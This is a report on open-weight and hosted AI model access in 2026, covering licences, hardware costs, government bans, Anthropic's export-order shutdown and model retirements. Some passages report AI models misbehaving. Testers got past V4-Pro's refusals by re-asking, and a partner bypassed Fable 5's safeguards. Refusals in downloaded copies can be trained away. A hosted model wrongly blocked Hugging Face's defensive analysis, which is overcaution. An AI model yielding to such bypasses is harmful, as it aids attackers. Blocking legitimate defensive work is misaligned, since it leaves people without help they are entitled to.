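Meta kept the promise just over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model. Meta released the weights under its own Muse Model License rather than Apache 2.0. The licence's "limited commercial terms" let many developers, but not all, use the model without paying, so a business has to check whether it qualifies before relying on the model.

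The open version also differs from the hosted one. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it could not control the weights after release. A company that has tested Muse Spark 1.2 through the API should therefore test the open version before switching to it.

Running the model is expensive but possible outside a data centre. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta says it fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which have up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. For people without such machines, seven outside companies offered it through their own platforms on the first day, so customers no longer depended on Meta alone.

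By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Three days before the release, Meta had launched Muse Wonder and a stronger variant, Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) calls them the company's most advanced models for complicated real-world tasks and connects them to its efforts to earn money from subscriptions. Meta described Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, which implies that the weights of the more advanced Wonder models were not public.

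### What Llama users kept and what they lost

A company that had saved Llama 4 before April 2026 could still run it afterwards. It kept its licence and its ownership of any version it had fine-tuned. It could also use the model through another host, since Meta lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms as hosts. Downloaded copies would keep working even if Meta retired Llama, which Griffin and Wagner wrote in August "appears to be heading toward retirement". Meta's developer website continued to list Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models.

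The company lost the chance to use Meta's next model on similar terms. Between April and October it could stay with Llama while competitors used something much better, switch to another developer's weights, or rent a hosted model. Each option had a drawback. Fine-tuning changes the weights of one particular model, so the company could reuse its training examples on a different model but would have to repeat the training and the tests. In August, Muse Glimmer became another option if a small model was good enough.

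The Llama licence does not require Meta to correct faults, so users would have no claim against Meta if it stopped work on Llama. They could still repair the model themselves or use someone else's published repair, because the licence allows modified copies. This is a reasonable fallback for a large company with engineers, but a small clinic would probably be left with an ageing model.

Newcomers are in a weaker position than existing users. In its FAQ, Meta advises people who cannot find the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in its download system to use the Llama 3.3 model of the same size as a high-performance replacement. That is good advice for someone starting a project, but it doesn't help a hospital that approved Llama 3.1, failed to keep a copy and now has to show how that exact model behaved. The hospital would have to find another copy and check that nobody had altered it.

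### Strategy or commitment?

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his essay of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg makes much the same argument about concentrated power as in 2024, but applies it to "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He considers it most dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

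There is a decent case that this commitment will last. Meta said in April that it would release open models, and it did. It made a more specific promise in August and kept that too, with a model far larger than Glimmer. Glimmer's licence is more generous than any Llama licence, which is hard to explain if Meta only wanted a reputation for openness. Self-interest could also sustain the policy for years. Zuckerberg wants American open models to beat Chinese ones, and Nolan suggests that openness sets Meta apart from its rivals and gives it a political argument for government support.

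But Zuckerberg commits to less in the essay than his argument seems to require. He wrote that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon", without specifying which models or for how long. He mostly describes superintelligence reaching everyone through a service that is free or as cheap as possible, and Axios reports that paid versions will use an auction to allocate computing power. Meta can change or withdraw such a service, and people can have wide access to it without holding the weights, so "broadly distributed" does not mean downloadable.

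According to the essay, Meta's independent directors will also approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This may be a useful restraint on Zuckerberg, who controls the company, but the essay doesn't give the directors the job of making Meta publish weights that it would rather sell.

Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) considered the essay self-serving. One of them, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, still agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. His position is sensible, because the benefits of a published model do not depend on why the company published it.

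Meta's motive matters for predicting its next release, and the record favours the view that its openness was always conditional. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing weights suited a company that did not sell models. Meta then began to sell them, and released its next flagship without weights. When it resumed releasing weights, it put the lightest terms on a small model, published a larger one under its own licence, and kept its newest models for a product meant to bring in subscriptions. Meta seems to decide with each release how much it can give away without hurting its business.

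The case that Meta has a lasting commitment to open weights would be much stronger if it published the weights of Muse Wonder while still selling the model, or bound itself to release the weights of each flagship within a fixed time. Until then, a company choosing Muse Spark Open should ask whether that model, under its current licence, would meet the company's needs if Meta never published another open model.

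## DeepSeek, Kimi and other models under permissive licences: what stays out of reach

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, imposes almost none of the conditions that Meta attaches to Llama. It became widely known in January 2025 for its R1 model. According to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek has since released V4.1-Flash, which anyone may download, change and sell. However, most people don't have the hardware to run it, and DeepSeek has no duty to publish the weights of future models.

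### DeepSeek's licence and Kimi's

DeepSeek released V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in April 2026 under the MIT licence. Its download page for a July update of V4-Flash applies the licence to the model weights as well as the repository. V4.1-Flash followed in September under the same licence, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports. The licence allows even a company with a billion users to build on any of these models, in the EU or elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, also classes the May 2025 update of R1 as unrestricted.

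Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, has been adding conditions to the licences for its Kimi models. In July 2025 it released K2 under the MIT licence with one extra paragraph. Anyone could still use the model, but commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows model releases, noted that the K3 licence goes further and drops the "modified MIT" label.

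Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, gives the full text of the licence. It keeps the naming rule and adds a condition for any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that gives others direct access to language models, for instance through an API. If the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, whether or not the revenue comes from Kimi, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Because the clause covers "any commercial purpose", a cloud company over that limit would need the agreement to put K3 in a shopping app, even if it sold access only to other models.

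| User | DeepSeek V4 or V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| University running the model for its own research | Free | Free |
| App with 150 million monthly users | Free | Free, but must display "Kimi K3" |
| Small host with total revenue of $5 million a year | Free | Free |
| Cloud company with revenue of $50 million, selling access to the model | Free | Needs an agreement with Moonshot |

The hospital that wants help with discharge letters sells no access to models, so it needs no agreement. It is less clear whether the naming rule applies, because Moonshot exempts internal use only if the model's outputs do not reach third parties, and a discharge letter goes to a patient. A private hospital that earns more than $20 million a month might therefore have to display "Kimi K3" on its letter-writing screen. This burden is trivial, but the MIT licence has no such requirement.

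Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* describes the K3 licence as modified MIT, but that was K2's licence. Willison credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" in its own materials. K3's licence belongs with the restricted ones, because Moonshot can refuse permission to a large hosting provider.

### Copies and competing hosts

DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash on Thursday 10 September and announced that, from the following Monday, it would answer every request for V4-Pro, then its flagship, with the new model. Customers would pay less for a model that DeepSeek considers better. But a hospital that had tested V4-Pro on several hundred old cases would have had four days to repeat those tests on the new model.

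Anyone who had saved the V4-Pro weights could keep running them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, counts this among the benefits of open weights, which it calls "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". People who ran the model themselves were also unaffected when DeepSeek quadrupled its API prices in August 2026 and cut them in September.

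People who cannot run a model can still benefit from the licence, because it lets other companies run the model for them. Nvidia offers the July update as a trial service on its own machines (*DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, 2026), though users must also accept Nvidia's terms. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF* is a copy converted for use on local computers. Hosting models for others is now a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

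DeepSeek cannot shut these services down, but each host can drop the model when it stops being profitable. Each host also has to set the model up properly. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran V4-Pro on rented chips, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published test results to rule out errors in its own set-up. A hospital that changes hosts should run a similar check with its old cases.

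Moonshot has more influence over who hosts K3. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the $20 million limit is "comically low" and likely to cover almost every cloud platform that resells models, and Moonshot will probably take a share of the hosts' revenue. Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on the day the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. So customers could switch from Moonshot immediately, but few would have saved money.

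### What the hardware costs

The memory needed to store a model, in bytes, is its number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each one, divided by eight. One trillion parameters at 8 bits each take 1,000 gigabytes. An accelerator, the specialised chip that runs AI models, often has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). Storing each parameter in 4 bits loses some precision but halves the size to 500 gigabytes, which requires at least 7 accelerators.

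DeepSeek and Moonshot already compress their files to between 4 and 5 bits per parameter. According to 4o4-ai's *DeepSeek V4 almost on the frontier a fraction of the price*, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in 865 gigabytes, which works out at about 4.3 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion in 1,560 gigabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. A user cannot expect to halve these files again without a noticeable loss of quality.

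Accelerator prices vary by chip, supplier and month. The table uses round figures of $30,000 to buy an accelerator and $3 an hour to rent one.

| Model | Weights | 80 GB accelerators, at least | To buy | To rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 | $390,000 | $342,000 |
| One trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 | $210,000 | $184,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 160 GB | 2 | $60,000 | $53,000 |
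| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 865 GB | 11 | $330,000 | $289,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 20 | $600,000 | $526,000 |

These are minimums for holding the weights. V4-Flash would fill two accelerators, and DeepSeek's sample command spreads it over four. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and more for each simultaneous user. DeepSeek has greatly reduced this extra memory. V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token, so a million-token conversation takes less than a gigabyte. The same conversation would have taken nearly 400 gigabytes at the rate of DeepSeek's first model, from 2023.

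All the models in the table except the imaginary one use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part.

Suppose the hospital writes 50,000 letters a year with K3, and each takes 5,000 tokens of notes and produces 1,000 tokens of text. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, each letter would cost 3 cents, or $1,500 for the year. Even if the model wrote ten times as much while reasoning, the bill would be about $8,000. Renting enough accelerators to hold K3 would cost $526,000 a year. Renting them for only two hours a night and writing the letters in a batch would still cost about $44,000.

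On these numbers, running K3 itself makes sense for a hospital only if it needs the privacy or the fixed version enough to pay for them. A large company with constant demand might save money, since it would spread the cost of the machines over billions of tokens. For everyone else, a smaller model is the realistic one to own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. Meta's Muse Glimmer is one recent model of that size.

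### Data, successors and support

DeepSeek says it trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, but the MIT licence gives nobody a right to see them. Moonshot's licence lists the weights, configuration files, training code and documentation, without mentioning training data.

US officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they can download K3 but cannot see what it was trained on, so they have to argue from dates and test scores. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* considers the accusation weak and quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the timing makes any influence from Fable 5 unlikely. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* takes the other side, arguing that the model's uneven results in cybersecurity fit the accusation.

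Access to future models is uncertain too. When DeepSeek retired V4-Pro, it promised a V4.1-Pro but gave no date. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and the company opened later ones after the first attracted little interest. Alibaba has tried keeping the most advanced version of its Qwen model for its own cloud.

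DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, and Moonshot may also go public. Investors could push both companies to offer their best models only as hosted services, although Moonshot found its customers by releasing free weights. The US government could also slow them down. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports new rules in November on remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese developers may want for training.

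Neither licence includes support. DeepSeek has offered to help people who plan to run V4.1-Flash on 2,000 accelerators, a hundred times as many as the hospital would need for K3. Smaller users have to rely on volunteers or pay a host.

### How far behind the best hosted models

Published estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models roughly three to eight months behind the best hosted ones. Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. In April, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind, while the tests DeepSeek chose suggested about two months. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4-Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

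*How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A likely explanation is that developers can train towards public tests, on purpose or by accident. A buyer should therefore give more weight to private tests, and most weight to a trial on the buyer's own work.

Epoch AI's broader index put the average gap at four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. In late October Artificial Analysis moved most of its own index to private test material, and the gap between the best hosted and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the newest estimate, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December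 and Amazon's Ergo 177.

Claims that the gap has closed usually depend on a narrower comparison. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. That result is little evidence of how the models compare on other work.

How much the delay matters depends on the job. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they say that K3 and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune. A hospital drafting letters will probably not miss the last few months of progress, but a software company may miss them if its competitors have the newest hosted model.

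### Bans and proposed bans

A permissive licence does not stop a government from banning a model or an employer from prohibiting it on work machines. The early bans were mainly about DeepSeek's own service. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025 because of how the company handled personal data, and Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government devices the following month. A clinic in Milan that ran the weights on its own computers would send no data to DeepSeek, so the Italian regulator's main concern would not apply to it.

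After K3 came out in July 2026, American officials considered further measures against Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, describes a plan to discourage their use through procurement rules and security warnings, without an outright ban. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would cut off American access to their technology without a government licence. According to Just Security, officials also raised the idea of restricting transactions under a national emergency declaration.

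The industry mostly objected. In a letter, 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures against Chinese companies that distil American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put the developers on the Entity List by mid-October, and describes bans on government purchasing as one of the measures being used instead.

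A wider ban would face legal and practical problems. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, argues that courts might treat a download as a transfer of information, which is exempt from some of these powers. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban would apply to an American firm running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a version improved by an American start-up. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights and thinks export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

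Moonshot's contract requirement makes K3 easier to restrict. If an American host needs an agreement with Moonshot, officials can forbid the agreement, whereas a host of V4.1-Flash has no dealings with DeepSeek to forbid. Sanctions on Moonshot could therefore remove K3 from the large American platforms, while a laboratory that had saved the file would keep it. If the law also reached private use, a hospital's saved copy would still run, but its lawyers would tell it to stop using the model.

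According to Just Security, China requires any developer, foreign or domestic, to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass its content controls before offering the model to the Chinese public.

### The argument over releases that nobody can recall

Permanent copies protect V4-Pro's users, but they would help criminals just as much, and nobody has found a way to restrict the copies to honest users.

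Supporters of open weights have a good example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Hugging Face asked a hosted American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then ran GLM-5.2, another open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines, and it worked. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more.

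Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Epoch AI has since published supporting evidence. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. With the model's help, they turned fixes for six releases into working one-click attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

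The safeguards on these models do little to prevent such use. When V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The developer of a hosted model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and fix weak safeguards. The developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy, and the copy's owner can often train the refusals away. AISI calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

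AISI put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted models at cybersecurity tasks, and Epoch AI's October estimate was 6 to 7 months. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses first. But the gap may be shrinking, since AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and some defenders, such as small hospitals, may not use the time at all.

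The Hugging Face case supports running a model on one's own machines more than it supports releasing every model to everyone. A hosted provider could have approved trusted defenders in advance and relaxed the safeguards for them. Hugging Face would probably have qualified, but a little-known company attacked outside working hours might not have. The Firefox result is harder for supporters of open release to answer, because the attacks worked and Z.ai cannot remove GLM-5.3 from computers that already have it.

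This makes the period before release unusually important. Just Security proposes safety tests for all models before they enter the American market, with the power to withdraw a model if later tests reveal a new fault. Withdrawal would have little effect on weights that people had already saved, so safety would depend mostly on the first test. Moonshot offered K3 only as a hosted model for eleven days before publishing the weights, but AISI planned its own tests for after publication, when Moonshot could no longer withhold the weights if the results were bad. Testing during those eleven days, or for a few more weeks if necessary, would have meant a short wait for users, who would still have received the same permanent copy.

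## Hosted models that were withdrawn, retired or restricted

People who saved V4-Pro or Kimi K3 can run them whatever the developers do next. Customers of a hosted model have no copy, so they lose access when a government orders the developer to withdraw the model, when the developer retires it, or when account rules exclude them.

### The export order against Anthropic

In early June 2026, Anthropic's two most advanced models were Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as limited to trusted users. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately.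 Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The programmer Simon Willison tested his access to Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. His log (Willison, 2026) shows normal responses until 9:58 p.m. Eastern and an error a minute later, about four and a half hours after the letter arrived. 9to5Mac reports that open Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's apps ended with an error, and new ones ran on the user's default model or the older Opus 4.8. It also reports that software calling Fable 5 through the API failed until someone switched it to another model.

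A hospital that used Fable 5 through the API to draft its discharge letters would have had no letters that night. Its engineers could have switched to Opus 4.8 by Monday, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. But the hospital might never have tested that model on its past cases.

The government and Anthropic disagree about whether any of this was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

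Later events partly support both sides. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a program that screens requests) which, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, so the old safeguards evidently needed fixing. But The Free Press Journal also reports Anthropic's statement that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, a worldwide shutdown looks like a heavy response.

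Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two export-law powers that the department relied on for the order. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Neither had been used before to control access to a running model. When a customer uses an API, the weights stay on the maker's servers, and the department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power. Rozenshtein still considers the legal basis plausible, though he thinks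 it is weakest for a ban on all foreign use.

The procedure was quick. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order sets up voluntary government testing of advanced models |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic switches both off |
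| 26 June | Commerce lets selected partners use Mythos 5; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports government clearance for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration completes its testing framework but does not publish it |

On 1 July Fable 5 was back in Anthropic's own products, but Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July and had to buy credits after that.

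### GPT-5.6 and approval without a licence

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company began with a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports a stricter arrangement, in which officials approved each of about 20 launch partners. In its announcement, OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

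No law required OpenAI to wait. The executive order of 2 June states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models, and the White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, thinks these denials mean little. He argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. In his view, the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one, and the order against Anthropic is a threat to any company that declines to cooperate.

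Conner works for a think tank that opposes the administration, and he cannot show that OpenAI complied out of fear. But the timing supports him, because OpenAI accepted a delay it publicly disliked two weeks after its main competitor lost its best products overnight. In July, CNBC reported in an article republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had also begun choosing which organisations get new models first, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves.

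An informal system is less predictable for customers than a licensing law, which would normally set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, notes that the framework was still secret. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Tech Policy Press sensibly proposes judging such a framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can tell what brings a model under review. A hospital planning to adopt a model next spring cannot tell, so it cannot estimate the risk of a delay.

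Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that under the framework the White House asks only the makers of closed American models with leading hacking abilities to submit them for testing, and exempts American open-weight models. The exemption suits users of Meta's Muse Spark Open or Amazon's Ergo, but it is hard to defend as a safety rule, because testing before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

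### GPT-4o's two retirements

Makers withdraw far more models than governments do, usually to free up chips for newer ones. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and long used as the standard model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without warning. Many users were angry. Some had built their working habits around the model, and others wrote about it as a friend they had lost. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. The following week he promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired it.

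On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only 15 days' notice. OpenAI justified this by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure makes demand look lower than it was, because only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o since August, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

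OpenAI treated software developers better than people who used the app. In November 2025 it gave developers about three months' notice that the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o would end in mid-February. Other versions of GPT-4o stayed available through the API when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. The difference makes commercial sense because a developer who loses a model has to rewrite and retest a product. But people who relied on GPT-4o every day through the app had no contract, no fixed version and hardly any time to adjust.

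### What the makers' retirement policies promise

OpenAI keeps a public page that lists API models due for retirement, each with a shutdown date and a suggested replacement. It gave developers six months' notice before shutting down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, and three months' notice before shutting down the GPT-4.5 preview in July 2025.

Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists, a promise OpenAI has not matched. Anthropic could therefore make a retired model available again. It retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app.

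Preserving the weights is better than deleting them because it allows Anthropic to bring a retired model back, but the decision is still Anthropic's. A hospital that has to show in 2028 how a retired model behaved in 2026 would need Anthropic to agree to run it.

Sixty days is enough to repeat a few hundred tests and change some software, but it is short for a hospital whose safety committee meets every quarter, or for a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment after a journal's reviewers reply. Either could ask for a longer period in a negotiated contract. No retirement policy covers a government order. Fable 5's customers, for example, got no notice.

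### Exclusion by country, owner and identity

Some people can also lose access to a hosted model while it stays online for others. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and neither list includes China. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document from a supported country before they can use some of its advanced models through the API.

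In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the customer itself operates. Its main reasons were that such companies might have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services under their home country's laws, and that they might use its models to help build competing ones. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

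Under this rule, a hospital in Singapore could lose access to Claude if a Chinese group bought 51% of the hospital, even if its doctors, patients and use of the model stayed the same. The hospital could still use V4.1-Flash or Muse Glimmer, whose licences do not restrict users by ownership.

Anthropic based its September rule on ownership, while the Commerce Department based its June order on nationality, so the two affected different people. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June order covered foreign employees of American companies and network defenders in partner countries. An ownership rule would have let most of them keep their access.

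The narrowest form of access is a programme for vetted users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to a few partners in Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers could exploit them. When Mythos 5 returned in the summer, it went first to selected American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic said it would work with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

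There is a good argument for this kind of restriction, since vetting lets the maker help a hospital's security team without helping the gang trying to extort it. The restriction works much less well for organisations that nobody thinks to invite. A large American hospital chain might get access, but a clinic in Milan facing the same attackers would probably have to wait for others to publish the fixes.

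### What a customer can claim

Account terms leave most of these risks with the customer. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users let the company suspend an account if the user broke its rules, or to comply with the law or prevent harm. It could also discontinue a service if it gave notice and refunded prepaid fees for unused service. The terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much work depended on the model. OpenAI had to give 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that seriously disadvantaged users, but users who disliked the changes could only stop using the service.

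Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms for businesses were somewhat different. They allowed the company to suspend service where the law prohibited providing it, and excluded liability for losses the suspension caused. A business cut off on 12 June would therefore have had little to claim.

That may be why one customer sued the government instead. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Legion, a small company in San Jose, California, that builds drafting tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, and the order would have stopped their work even if Anthropic had been able to apply it by nationality. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, partly on the ground that the Commerce Department had exceeded its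 powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which restored Legion's access sooner than most lawsuits could have and may have left the court little to decide.

The case shows that the courts are too slow for this problem. Legion depended on the model every working day, and even a quick ruling would have taken weeks.

### What users get in return

Most people who use AI rely on hosted models despite these withdrawals and restrictions. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them without paying. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people within days of its launch. Hardly any of these people could have afforded the machines to run even DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash. A student with an old phone can use a strong hosted model for free, which helps that student more than any licence for downloaded weights.

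Prices for a given level of ability have also fallen. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 when it launched in March 2023. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model of June 2026, costs $1 and $6 and is far more capable. The middle model, Terra, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price.

The price of a given level of quality falls each year, but the newest flagship model has recently become more expensive. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in August 2025, while GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 and $30.

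| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 50,000 discharge letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $550 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15 | $1,375 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $2,750 |

The last column uses the same assumption as before, 5,000 tokens of notes and 1,000 tokens of text for each letter. In many places, a year's letters would cost the hospital less than employing one engineer for a week, even with Sol.

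Hosting also lets a maker fix a model for everyone at once. Every Fable 5 user had Anthropic's new classifier from the day the model returned. OpenAI checks some GPT-5.6 answers as the model writes them, and can pause an answer so that a larger model can review it. It can also look back over an account's earlier conversations for signs of persistent misuse. A maker can't impose these measures on someone running a downloaded model.

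These protections also cause problems for honest users. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes delay or block legitimate work, especially in security, where attack and defence can look alike at first. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. Customers using Fable 5 also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. A hospital's lawyers would need to consider this before the hospital sent patients' notes to the model.

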